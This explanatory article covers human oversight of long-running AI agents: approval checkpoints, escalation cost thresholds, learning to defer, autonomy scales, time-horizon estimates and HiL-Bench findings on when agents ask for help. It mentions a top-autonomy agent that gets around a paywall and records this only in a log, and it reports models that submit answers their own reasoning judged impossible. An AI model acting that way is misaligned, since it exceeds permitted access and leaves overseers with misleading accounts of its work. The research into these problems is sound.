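# Human-in-the-loop design for long-running AI agents

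## Long-running agents and the points where people step in

Human-in-the-loop design is the practice of building an automated system so that people take part in its decisions at chosen moments. For much of the practice's history, those people sat at a console and watched. A long-running AI agent instead uses tools to pursue a task for hours, days or months, mostly without a person watching. The delegator hands over a job, turns to other things, and hears from the agent when it needs something or has finished. The reviewer approves or checks the agent's work. In a small firm, the delegator and the reviewer are often the same person.

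Businesses now delegate this way fairly routinely. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before.

### The agent loop and the absent person

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the system carries it out with a tool, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Two layers of ordinary software surround the model. The harness runs the loop, turning the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, memory and services.

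For instance, when an agent buys hinges, the model produces an order and the harness sends it to the supplier's system. If the reply is "out of stock", the harness adds it to the model's input, and the model's next plan names another supplier. The harness can also include approval checkpoints, because its code can hold back an order regardless of what the model has produced.

In a chat, a person reads each reply before anything follows from it. When an agent works asynchronously, no one reads each step first. A question from the agent may go unanswered overnight while a price offer expires, and the agent has to decide whether to act or wait.

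An agent's actions also accumulate between human checks. Suppose an agent that places 15 orders a day misreads a box of 100 screws as a single screw. If nobody checks its work for ten working days, it will have placed 150 orders, many of them based on a wrong stock figure. Reid and colleagues count long-horizon planning among the things agents currently do worst, partly because early errors compound over every later step and partly because there is no ground truth to check a plan against.

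Instructions can also become outdated, which is easier to miss. "Use the cheapest approved supplier" may be sensible on the first of the month but foolish by the twelfth, after that supplier has missed two deliveries. The delegator would no longer give the instruction but has not withdrawn it. The basic loop does not catch this because it checks outcomes against the instructions without checking whether the delegator would still want those instructions followed.

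### One month of purchasing

In an invented example, a small furniture maker hands its June purchasing to an agent, and the operations manager both delegates the work and reviews it. The manager can act at five points.

**Setting limits beforehand.** Before 1 June the manager sets a budget of €60,000, a list of twelve suppliers and a rule that any order above €2,000 needs approval. If the budget is written only in the agent's instructions, it holds only as long as the model follows them, whereas a cap enforced by the harness or the bank holds even if the model doesn't. Limits apply when the manager is not watching, but they cover only the situations the manager thought of in advance.

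**Answering questions.** On 4 June the agent has to buy hinges but doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, an example that Wang and colleagues also use. It can escalate, which means passing a decision to a person, by sending a clarifying question. It can also search earlier orders for the answer, or compare prices, which doesn't depend on the answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can search or do other work while it waits for a reply, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the answer first.

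**Approving actions.** On 11 June the agent selects a timber order for €3,400. A permission check runs before an action and either allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It holds this order. The manager has a smaller role than with the hinges, where the agent lacked a fact, because the agent has already chosen and the manager can only accept or refuse. The approval is useless if it comes after the supplier's quote has expired.

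**Watching and interrupting.** On 17 June the manager happens to open the activity log, sees three orders for the same varnish and halts the agent, though nobody has asked for help. By watching, a person can catch a mistake that the limits don't cover and the agent hasn't detected, while most of the month's money is still unspent. But someone has to keep watching on all the days when nothing is wrong, and halting the agent does not bring back varnish that is already on a lorry.

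**Reviewing results.** On 30 June the manager compares deliveries, invoices and stock. The manager now has more information than at any earlier point but fewer ways to change the outcome. The firm may be able to return the varnish, but it cannot recover a week of production lost to missing hinges. The review can mainly improve July, through a lower approval limit or a shorter list of suppliers.

The manager chooses when to set limits, watch and review, but questions and approval requests arrive when the agent's work produces them, so they tend to queue. Several agents can share one queue, and usage data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show that people already run several at once.

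### Where the ideas come from

The problem is older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and manipulator arms with varying amounts of computer help. Most later scales of automation derive from its ten-level scale.

A manipulator built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period shows what such help looked like. An operator could store a short program for taking a nut off a bolt. The gripper made a half turn, pulled, measured the resisting force, and repeated these steps if the nut still held. Once the nut was free, the computer returned control to the operator, who could also interrupt at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. The engineers distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on a task together,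 from trading it, where one hands it over completely. With long-running agents, control is almost entirely traded, and the operator is away while the agent works.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software in which either the person or the program may take the next step. Its test case, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, weighed the costs and benefits, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If the user ignored a question, LookOut took that as a no. It waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was harmless enough, since the user was at the screen and could bring LookOut back with a click.

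When an agent schedules meetings for a group, one user's failure to answer it can hold up everyone else. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the Electric Elves, software assistants that about ten members of a research group in California used heavily between June and December 2000. Each user's assistant, called Friday, tracked whether its user would make a meeting and could delay or cancel it. An early version learned from examples when to leave a decision to the user, but it then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues stood in the meeting room.

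The researchers added a time-out that returned control to the Friday agent after five minutes without a reply. This helped but also caused some serious failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out forced it into a choice it was not equipped to make. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

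Neither waiting forever nor a fixed time-out was good enough, so the replacement planned a whole sequence in advance, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting once to allow more time, asking again, and only then deciding. It compared sequences by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and colleagues' wasted time lowered a sequence's score. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model gave an expected utility of 14.8 for Friday deciding alone, −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking and then taking control back.

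Scerri and colleagues report that the catastrophic mistakes never recurred. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the users were their own research group and a wrongly cancelled meeting does little harm. The tactic of postponing a deadline carries over well to other agents. A purchasing agent can ask a supplier to hold a quote until Monday, much as the Friday assistant postponed a meeting. Users could also set their own limits, and some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime.

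### A scale built around the user's role

Newer scales have to describe software that can do most of a job by itself. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's remaining role. They illustrate the levels with one request, a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States since 2022, and keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same at every level.

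| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share | Edits the plan, can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work, asks for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
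| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished study | Reads logs, can only shut the agent off |

For example, the levels differ in how the agent handles an article behind a paywall. At level 2, the agent reports the obstacle and the user decides whether the article is worth getting. At level 4, the agent asks for a password and skips whatever it still cannot open. At level 5, it finds a way around the paywall and reports this only in the log.

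Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can only do arithmetic can run unsupervised. This seems right, but the test they propose for measuring autonomy does not fit this view well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement step by step until the agent passes a set success rate. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. An agent with a better model would need less help and so would score as more autonomous, even if its design stayed the same.

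The levels also fit a kind of action better than a whole agent. The furniture maker's agent behaves like a level 3 agent about delivery times and like a level 4 agent about timber, and it places a €40 order for screws without involving anyone. A higher level is not always riskier. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a simple approval to do so, and judge the risks similar.

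Others have still adopted the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for classifying the agents that companies build for themselves, uses the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. The same term can mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one in which the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the person.

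### How long agents can work alone

The most widely used figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability. A 50% horizon of twelve hours means the agent should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert twelve hours.

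*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. These models were roughly the frontier early in 2026. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

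The doubling time is more certain than the 40-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

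The kind of work probably matters more to a delegator than any of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgement, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Purchasing includes both work that calls for judgement and work that is easy to verify. Software can check whether an invoice matches an order, but it can't as easily check whether a new supplier deserves trust.

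A horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, the models in METR's original tests had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. An agent might do a week of human work in an afternoon, leaving its reviewer with a week's worth of decisions all at once.

The purchasing agent is the opposite case. It runs for a month but spends much of that time waiting for suppliers, and most of its work is about three hundred small orders that would each take a human buyer minutes. A modest horizon would be enough for each order, but keeping the whole month within budget is a longer task, where a short horizon would start to cause problems. Figures for actual running time have to come from records of real use, such as those Anthropic has analysed for its coding agent, Claude Code.

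## The cost rule for acting or escalating

For each of the furniture maker's three hundred or so orders in June, the agent can either place the order or pass the decision to the manager. A simple rule for all these choices is to compare what each option costs on average.

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_l the cost of the labour that a review takes, and c_w the cost of a wrong decision that nobody reviews. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Escalating then costs c_l in every case. Acting costs nothing when the agent is right and c_w when it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

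escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The quantity on the right is the escalation threshold. Suppose an agent decides refund requests for an online shop, where a review takes $5 of staff time and a wrong decision costs $50. The threshold is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. An agent that is 97% likely to be right should act, since its errors cost $1.50 per decision on average, less than the $5 review. At 80%, its errors cost $10 on average, so it should escalate.

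The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 0.50. At four times it is 0.75, and at a hundred times it is 0.99. One agent therefore needs several thresholds, because a wrong supplier contract costs more than a wrong box of screws.

Firms seldom know either cost exactly. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated both for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They multiplied review time by reviewers' hourly pay, and based the cost of an error on the customers the firm could expect to lose over it. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, which puts the threshold at 0.36. By this estimate, the model should sometimes act even when it is more likely wrong than right. But c_w here includes only the firm's losses, not the harm to a user who sees a violent video.

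### Confidence that is too high or too low

The rule requires the true probability, but the agent has only an estimate. Suppose the refund agent estimates its chance of being right at 0.93 when it is really 0.88. Because 0.93 is above the threshold, the agent acts, at an expected cost of 0.12 × $50 = $6, when a review would have cost $5. It repeats this expected loss of $1 on every similar request.

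*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a general version of this. An agent that overestimates p by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount, and its expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether it over- or underestimates p. If the refund agent overestimates p by 0.05, it acts whenever the true probability is above 0.85, and it loses up to $2.50 on each decision where that probability is between 0.85 and 0.90. The bias doesn't change the agent's decisions when the true probability is far from the threshold.

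Calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, is necessary here but not enough. An agent's estimates also have to separate its good decisions from its bad ones. If half the refund requests are easy and the agent is right on 99% of them, and half are harder and it is right on 85%, an agent that reports 92% for every request is perfectly calibrated overall. It also acts on every request, at an average cost of $4. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would escalate the harder half, which would lower the average cost to $2.75.

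### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how language models make this choice without special training. They used records of real decisions and outcomes: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Eight models from four families each made a prediction, then saw that prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The prompt also supplied an accuracy signal, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans.

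All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. To compare the models, the researchers fitted a straight line to each one's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so their fitted lines stay above one half even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

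None of these thresholds is wrong, because the basic prompt gave no costs. A threshold of 53% suits work where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% suits work where it costs about twelve times as much. A firm that swaps one model for another may change this implied ratio without knowing it. Model size does not predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than the smaller one.

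The researchers then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer the model's estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages hid much of the error. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxicity condition. The measure is indirect, and a model might escalate less without the signal only because nothing in the prompt draws attention to possible errors. The inferred estimate would then overstate the model's confidence.

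The researchers then tried to correct the behaviour in two models by telling them that an error cost four times as much as escalating, letting them reason for longer, or both. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the cost rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
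| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For the Qwen model, neither change had much effect without the other. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences mean little, but the gain from combining the two is large.

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then made almost every decision correctly, including those about films, which it had not been trained on. Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own work, so it did the arithmetic properly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the accuracy threshold at 75%, it was right only 48%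 to 68% of the time.

This limits what the study can show about agents. An agent choosing a timber supplier has no decision tree showing that its choice is 91% likely to be right. It also has more than two options, because it can look up past orders, buy a small batch first or ask a narrower question. And nobody asks it after each step whether to escalate, so it has to recognise for itself that there is a decision to make.

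Software outside the model can supply part of the missing figure. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on past moderation decisions to predict when a language model was wrong, using the probabilities the language model gave its possible answers, its stated confidence and whether it had flagged missing evidence or an unclear policy. For GPT-4o-mini on one set of texts, this cut escalations from 331 to 148 compared with the best simple measure of confidence. The reported fall in cost, from $132 to $38, overstates the benefit, because the cost formula charges for missed errors and then also subtracts a saving for caught ones. At the study's own prices, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. Judging from the reported figures, both methods caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors, so the real gain was needing fewer than half as many reviews to catch about the same number of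 errors.

### Reviewers who also make mistakes

So far the reviewer has been perfect. For the hotel bookings this is plainly false, since no manager knows in advance which guests will cancel. Suppose instead that the reviewer is wrong with probability h, and that these errors cost c_w too. Escalating now costs c_l + h × c_w, and the rule becomes:

escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w − h

If the shop's reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The agent that was really 88% likely to be right should now act, because acting costs $6 and escalating costs $7.50.

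Both versions of the rule come from older work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In selective prediction, a classifier may decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. If each refusal has a constant cost c, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the first rule with c = c_l/c_w.

When a model declines a case, someone else has to decide it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes that person's expected loss in the calculation, an approach it calls learning to defer. It shows that selective prediction is the special case in which this loss is the same on every case. Its example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. So h has to be the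 reviewer's error rate on the kind of case in question, because an overall average can mislead.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that when review is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Adding a price for the expert's time gives the formula above. They also showed why training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help. In their example, an expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, but one trained together with the deferral rule can focus on the smaller group. A firm that rents a finished model usually can't train it this way, but it can still measure where its reviewers are weak.

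Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. Their system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and defers less as accuracy drops. On chest X-rays, this raised a standard score for how well sick and healthy cases are told apart from 0.792 to 0.837, but the expert was simulated, with exaggerated fatigue. In a test that replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points, and the smallest could not be distinguished from chance.

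Escalations can themselves cause the fatigue. In the simulations of *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), only the cases sent to the person tire them, so each escalation can make the next one less useful. A queue can also make escalation less worthwhile, because the reviewer takes longer to reach each case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) allows for this in its model.

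Applied literally, the formula makes an agent act alone more often when its reviewer is tired. That is reasonable for refunds but probably wrong for a decision that can wait until morning, because h will be lower after the reviewer has slept. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers gets little evidence about the expert, so it may not detect when the expert has recovered.

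### Why long runs are harder

The rule treats each decision separately, which causes trouble over a long run. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 200 steps right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Yet 0.99 is above the refund agent's threshold, so an agent applying that threshold to each step would never escalate.

The value of reviewing a step also depends on whether the other steps succeed. Suppose any error ruins a run worth $2,000, and a $5 review makes one step certain. Reviewing only one step raises the chance of success by about 0.14 percentage points, which is worth $2.70, less than the review costs. Reviewing all 200 steps costs $1,000 and prevents about $1,730 in expected losses. A review plan therefore has to cover the whole run, and c_w has to include the damage an error does later.

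Real steps are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the simple formula can underestimate success because an agent may recover from an error, or overestimate it because one error may make others more likely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22% of them. Across all ten models, however, average success on the long tasks was 50.5%, compared with a prediction of roughly 34%. The 13% is better taken as a warning about how errors accumulate than as a forecast for any particular agent.

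METR's time horizons allow a similar calculation for whole tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The horizon for success probability p is then ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, an agent should work unreviewed only when p is at least 0.90, which gives a factor of 0.15. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should therefore work unreviewed only on tasks of up to about six hours.

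Ord has since come to think that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this view, along with fitted curves of that shape for leading models. Those curves would cut the six hours to between about two and five. The paper also warns that the risk may not actually decline within individual tasks. Hard tasks tend to fail early and leave the easier ones running, so the average risk falls even if it stays constant within every task. Early checks are especially valuable only if the risk within a task starts high.

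### Updating the estimate during the work

As an agent works, it learns something about its chances of success, and it can use this to decide when to escalate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out the mathematics of this decision for a small language model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through.

The small model starts with a probability of success, say 0.60, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each step yields evidence, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. If that evidence is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and the probability drops to 0.43. Past runs with known results show how much each kind of evidence should count.

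Let b be the current probability, q the chance that the larger model gets the task right, γ the price of escalating, L the cost of a wrong answer and κ the cost of each further step, with T − t steps left. Finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L, and escalating costs γ + (1 − q)L. Escalating is cheaper when:

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The final term is zero at the last step, so the rule reduces to the one for a fallible reviewer, with q = 1 − h, γ = c_l and L = c_w.

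This formula compares escalating now with never escalating, so it leaves out the option of working a little longer and then deciding. In Shaikh's 40-step simulation, it set the first threshold at 0.83, well above the starting probability of 0.60, and 62% of tasks went to the larger model after a single step. A better schedule, computed backwards from the last step, includes the value of waiting for evidence. It kept the threshold below 0.1 for almost the whole run, then raised it to 0.75 at the end. It escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple formula. A constant threshold tuned by trial did nearly as well, at 95.8%.

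Shaikh also tried a constant threshold on 257 real programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. Escalating 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average less than a third of the way through, raised the success rate to 74.7%. The larger model's error rate was 19% overall but 44% on the 97 tasks that the small model failed. Human reviewers may well show a similar gap, so a firm should measure h on the cases that reach them.

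An agent can still compare costs and update its beliefs when it escalates to a person, but Shaikh's account of escalation fits this case less well. Shaikh's larger model is available at once and finishes the task itself. A person may take hours to reply, has to work out what the agent has done so far, and usually answers one question and hands the work back. Shaikh also counts only the costs of computing, escalation and a wrong final answer, so waiting for more evidence adds almost no cost. But an agent that buys timber while it gathers evidence may place orders that nobody can undo.

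*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) comes closer to this situation. It describes a system that recommends treatments and can defer to a clinician, who decides the current step before the system continues. At each step the system compares deferring now with deferring one step later, including the effect on the patient's long-term outcome, so it can defer before a bad treatment harms the patient. Estimating these effects requires records of clinicians' decisions and their results, and a delegator with a new kind of task often has no comparable records.

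The rule depends on a reliable running estimate of success, and language models' own estimates are poor so far. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models from around the start of 2026 estimate the chance of success on 100 programming tasks. After the work was done, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but its success rate was 22%. Confidence usually fell during the work, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found somewhat better results for eight models acting in physical environments. Their forecasts moved towards the real outcome during a task but were still too optimistic at the end.

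A record of past runs can easily correct an agent's average confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the estimates cut the typical gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. Rescaling could not improve the estimates' ability to separate good work from bad, which was only slightly better than chance. The corrected estimate would be near 35%, the model's actual success rate, for almost every task, so an agent with a threshold of 0.90 would escalate all of them.

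## How agents notice that they need help

Current models judge their own chances of success so poorly that an agent which waits for its confidence to drop may never ask for help. It can look for more specific signs instead. The agent may lack a fact that only a person has, such as the longest delivery time the furniture maker will accept for hinges, or it may face an obstacle that only a person can remove, such as the firm's locked account on a supplier's website.

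A locked account produces an error message, but a missing fact may produce no signal at all. The agent assumes that ten days is acceptable, the order goes through, and nobody learns of the mistake until the workshop runs out of hinges. Agents often don't notice that a fact is missing. They nearly always find the evidence of an obstacle, but quite often they carry on anyway.

### Facts that only a person has

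*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with incomplete coding requests performed up to 74% better when they could interact with the user. That result doesn't show whether an agent will ask for the right things when nobody tells it what is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this.

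HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. The agent repairs software in half of them and answers a question by writing a database query in the other half. Specialists in each field hid three to five pieces of information in every task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of these gaps are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request for a count of "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

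Each gap in HiL-Bench has one exact answer, which appears nowhere in the material the agent can read. The researchers rejected gaps that a developer could fill with a common default and checked that models almost never pass a task without the answers. Guessing is therefore never a good choice in the benchmark, though it often is in ordinary work, where an agent that needs screws can reasonably assume the usual length. A high score shows that an agent can find important gaps, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can avoid asking about unimportant ones.

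The agent can question a simulated person, played by a second language model that has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap on the list, this model returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". It also gives this reply to very broad questions, and it gives only one answer to a question that covers several gaps.

Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it had just the text of the tasks. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

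To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues use two shares and combine them:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps the agent asked about / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't raise it much by asking about everything. Unlike the escalation threshold, however, Ask-F1 doesn't account for the burden of a question or the harm from a mistake.

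The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Tasks and model | Full information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
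| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

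The falls are so steep partly because missing one gap fails the whole task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four in only 14% of attempts, and at least one of three attempts will succeed about 36% of the time. This is close to Claude's actual result on the database tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, well below its actual 17.3%, so the gaps it found were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

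Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the model families failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and proceeded confidently on wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column for economic resilience, even though the documentation stated that the database had no such column. The option to ask made little difference to these models because they seldom noticed that they were missing information.

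Claude Opus 4.6 was better at detecting gaps than at acting on them. In some runs it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway. Answers submitted against its own evidence made up 45% of one class of failures when Claude had nobody to ask and 40% when it could ask, though each figure is based on only 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 per task, but only about a third were relevant. It stalled less often when it could ask, though many of the actions it then took were wrong.

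These models date from early 2026, and later ones do far better. In early December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder at 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved, but they aren't comparable with those in the paper, where Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks.

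Some of the improvement may come from training on this kind of problem, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. Even so, a rise this large makes it doubtful that the failure patterns of early 2026 still describe current models. The best models still fail about one task in five, although Scale AI chose the tasks because strong models solve most of them when nothing is missing.

### Training agents to ask

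Ordinary training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that checked. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward good questions as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Ask-F1 gives a single figure at the end of a run, which offers little guidance on individual questions, so they split the reward. The model received 0.3 for each question that found a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also received the share of gaps it had found.

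A model that finds three of four gaps with five questions earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. In a task with four gaps, finding another gap adds 0.3 plus 0.25 at the end, so a question raises the expected score whenever it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. That threshold is low, and a manager who had to answer the questions might well want a higher one. A firm could raise it by increasing the penalty for irrelevant questions.

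The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others. Its precision, recall and share of tasks solved all rose. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though less than training on the same type did.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill, detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. They may be right, but both types of task use the same simulated person and the same rules for making gaps. The model may also have learned what sort of question this simulated person answers, which would help less with a real manager.

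The reward also depends on a prepared list of gaps, which real tasks don't come with. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes rewarding a question for how much its answer reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, however polite or fluent the question is. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses rewards to improve coding agents' questions, with the aim of reducing the burden on users.

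### When an answer still helps

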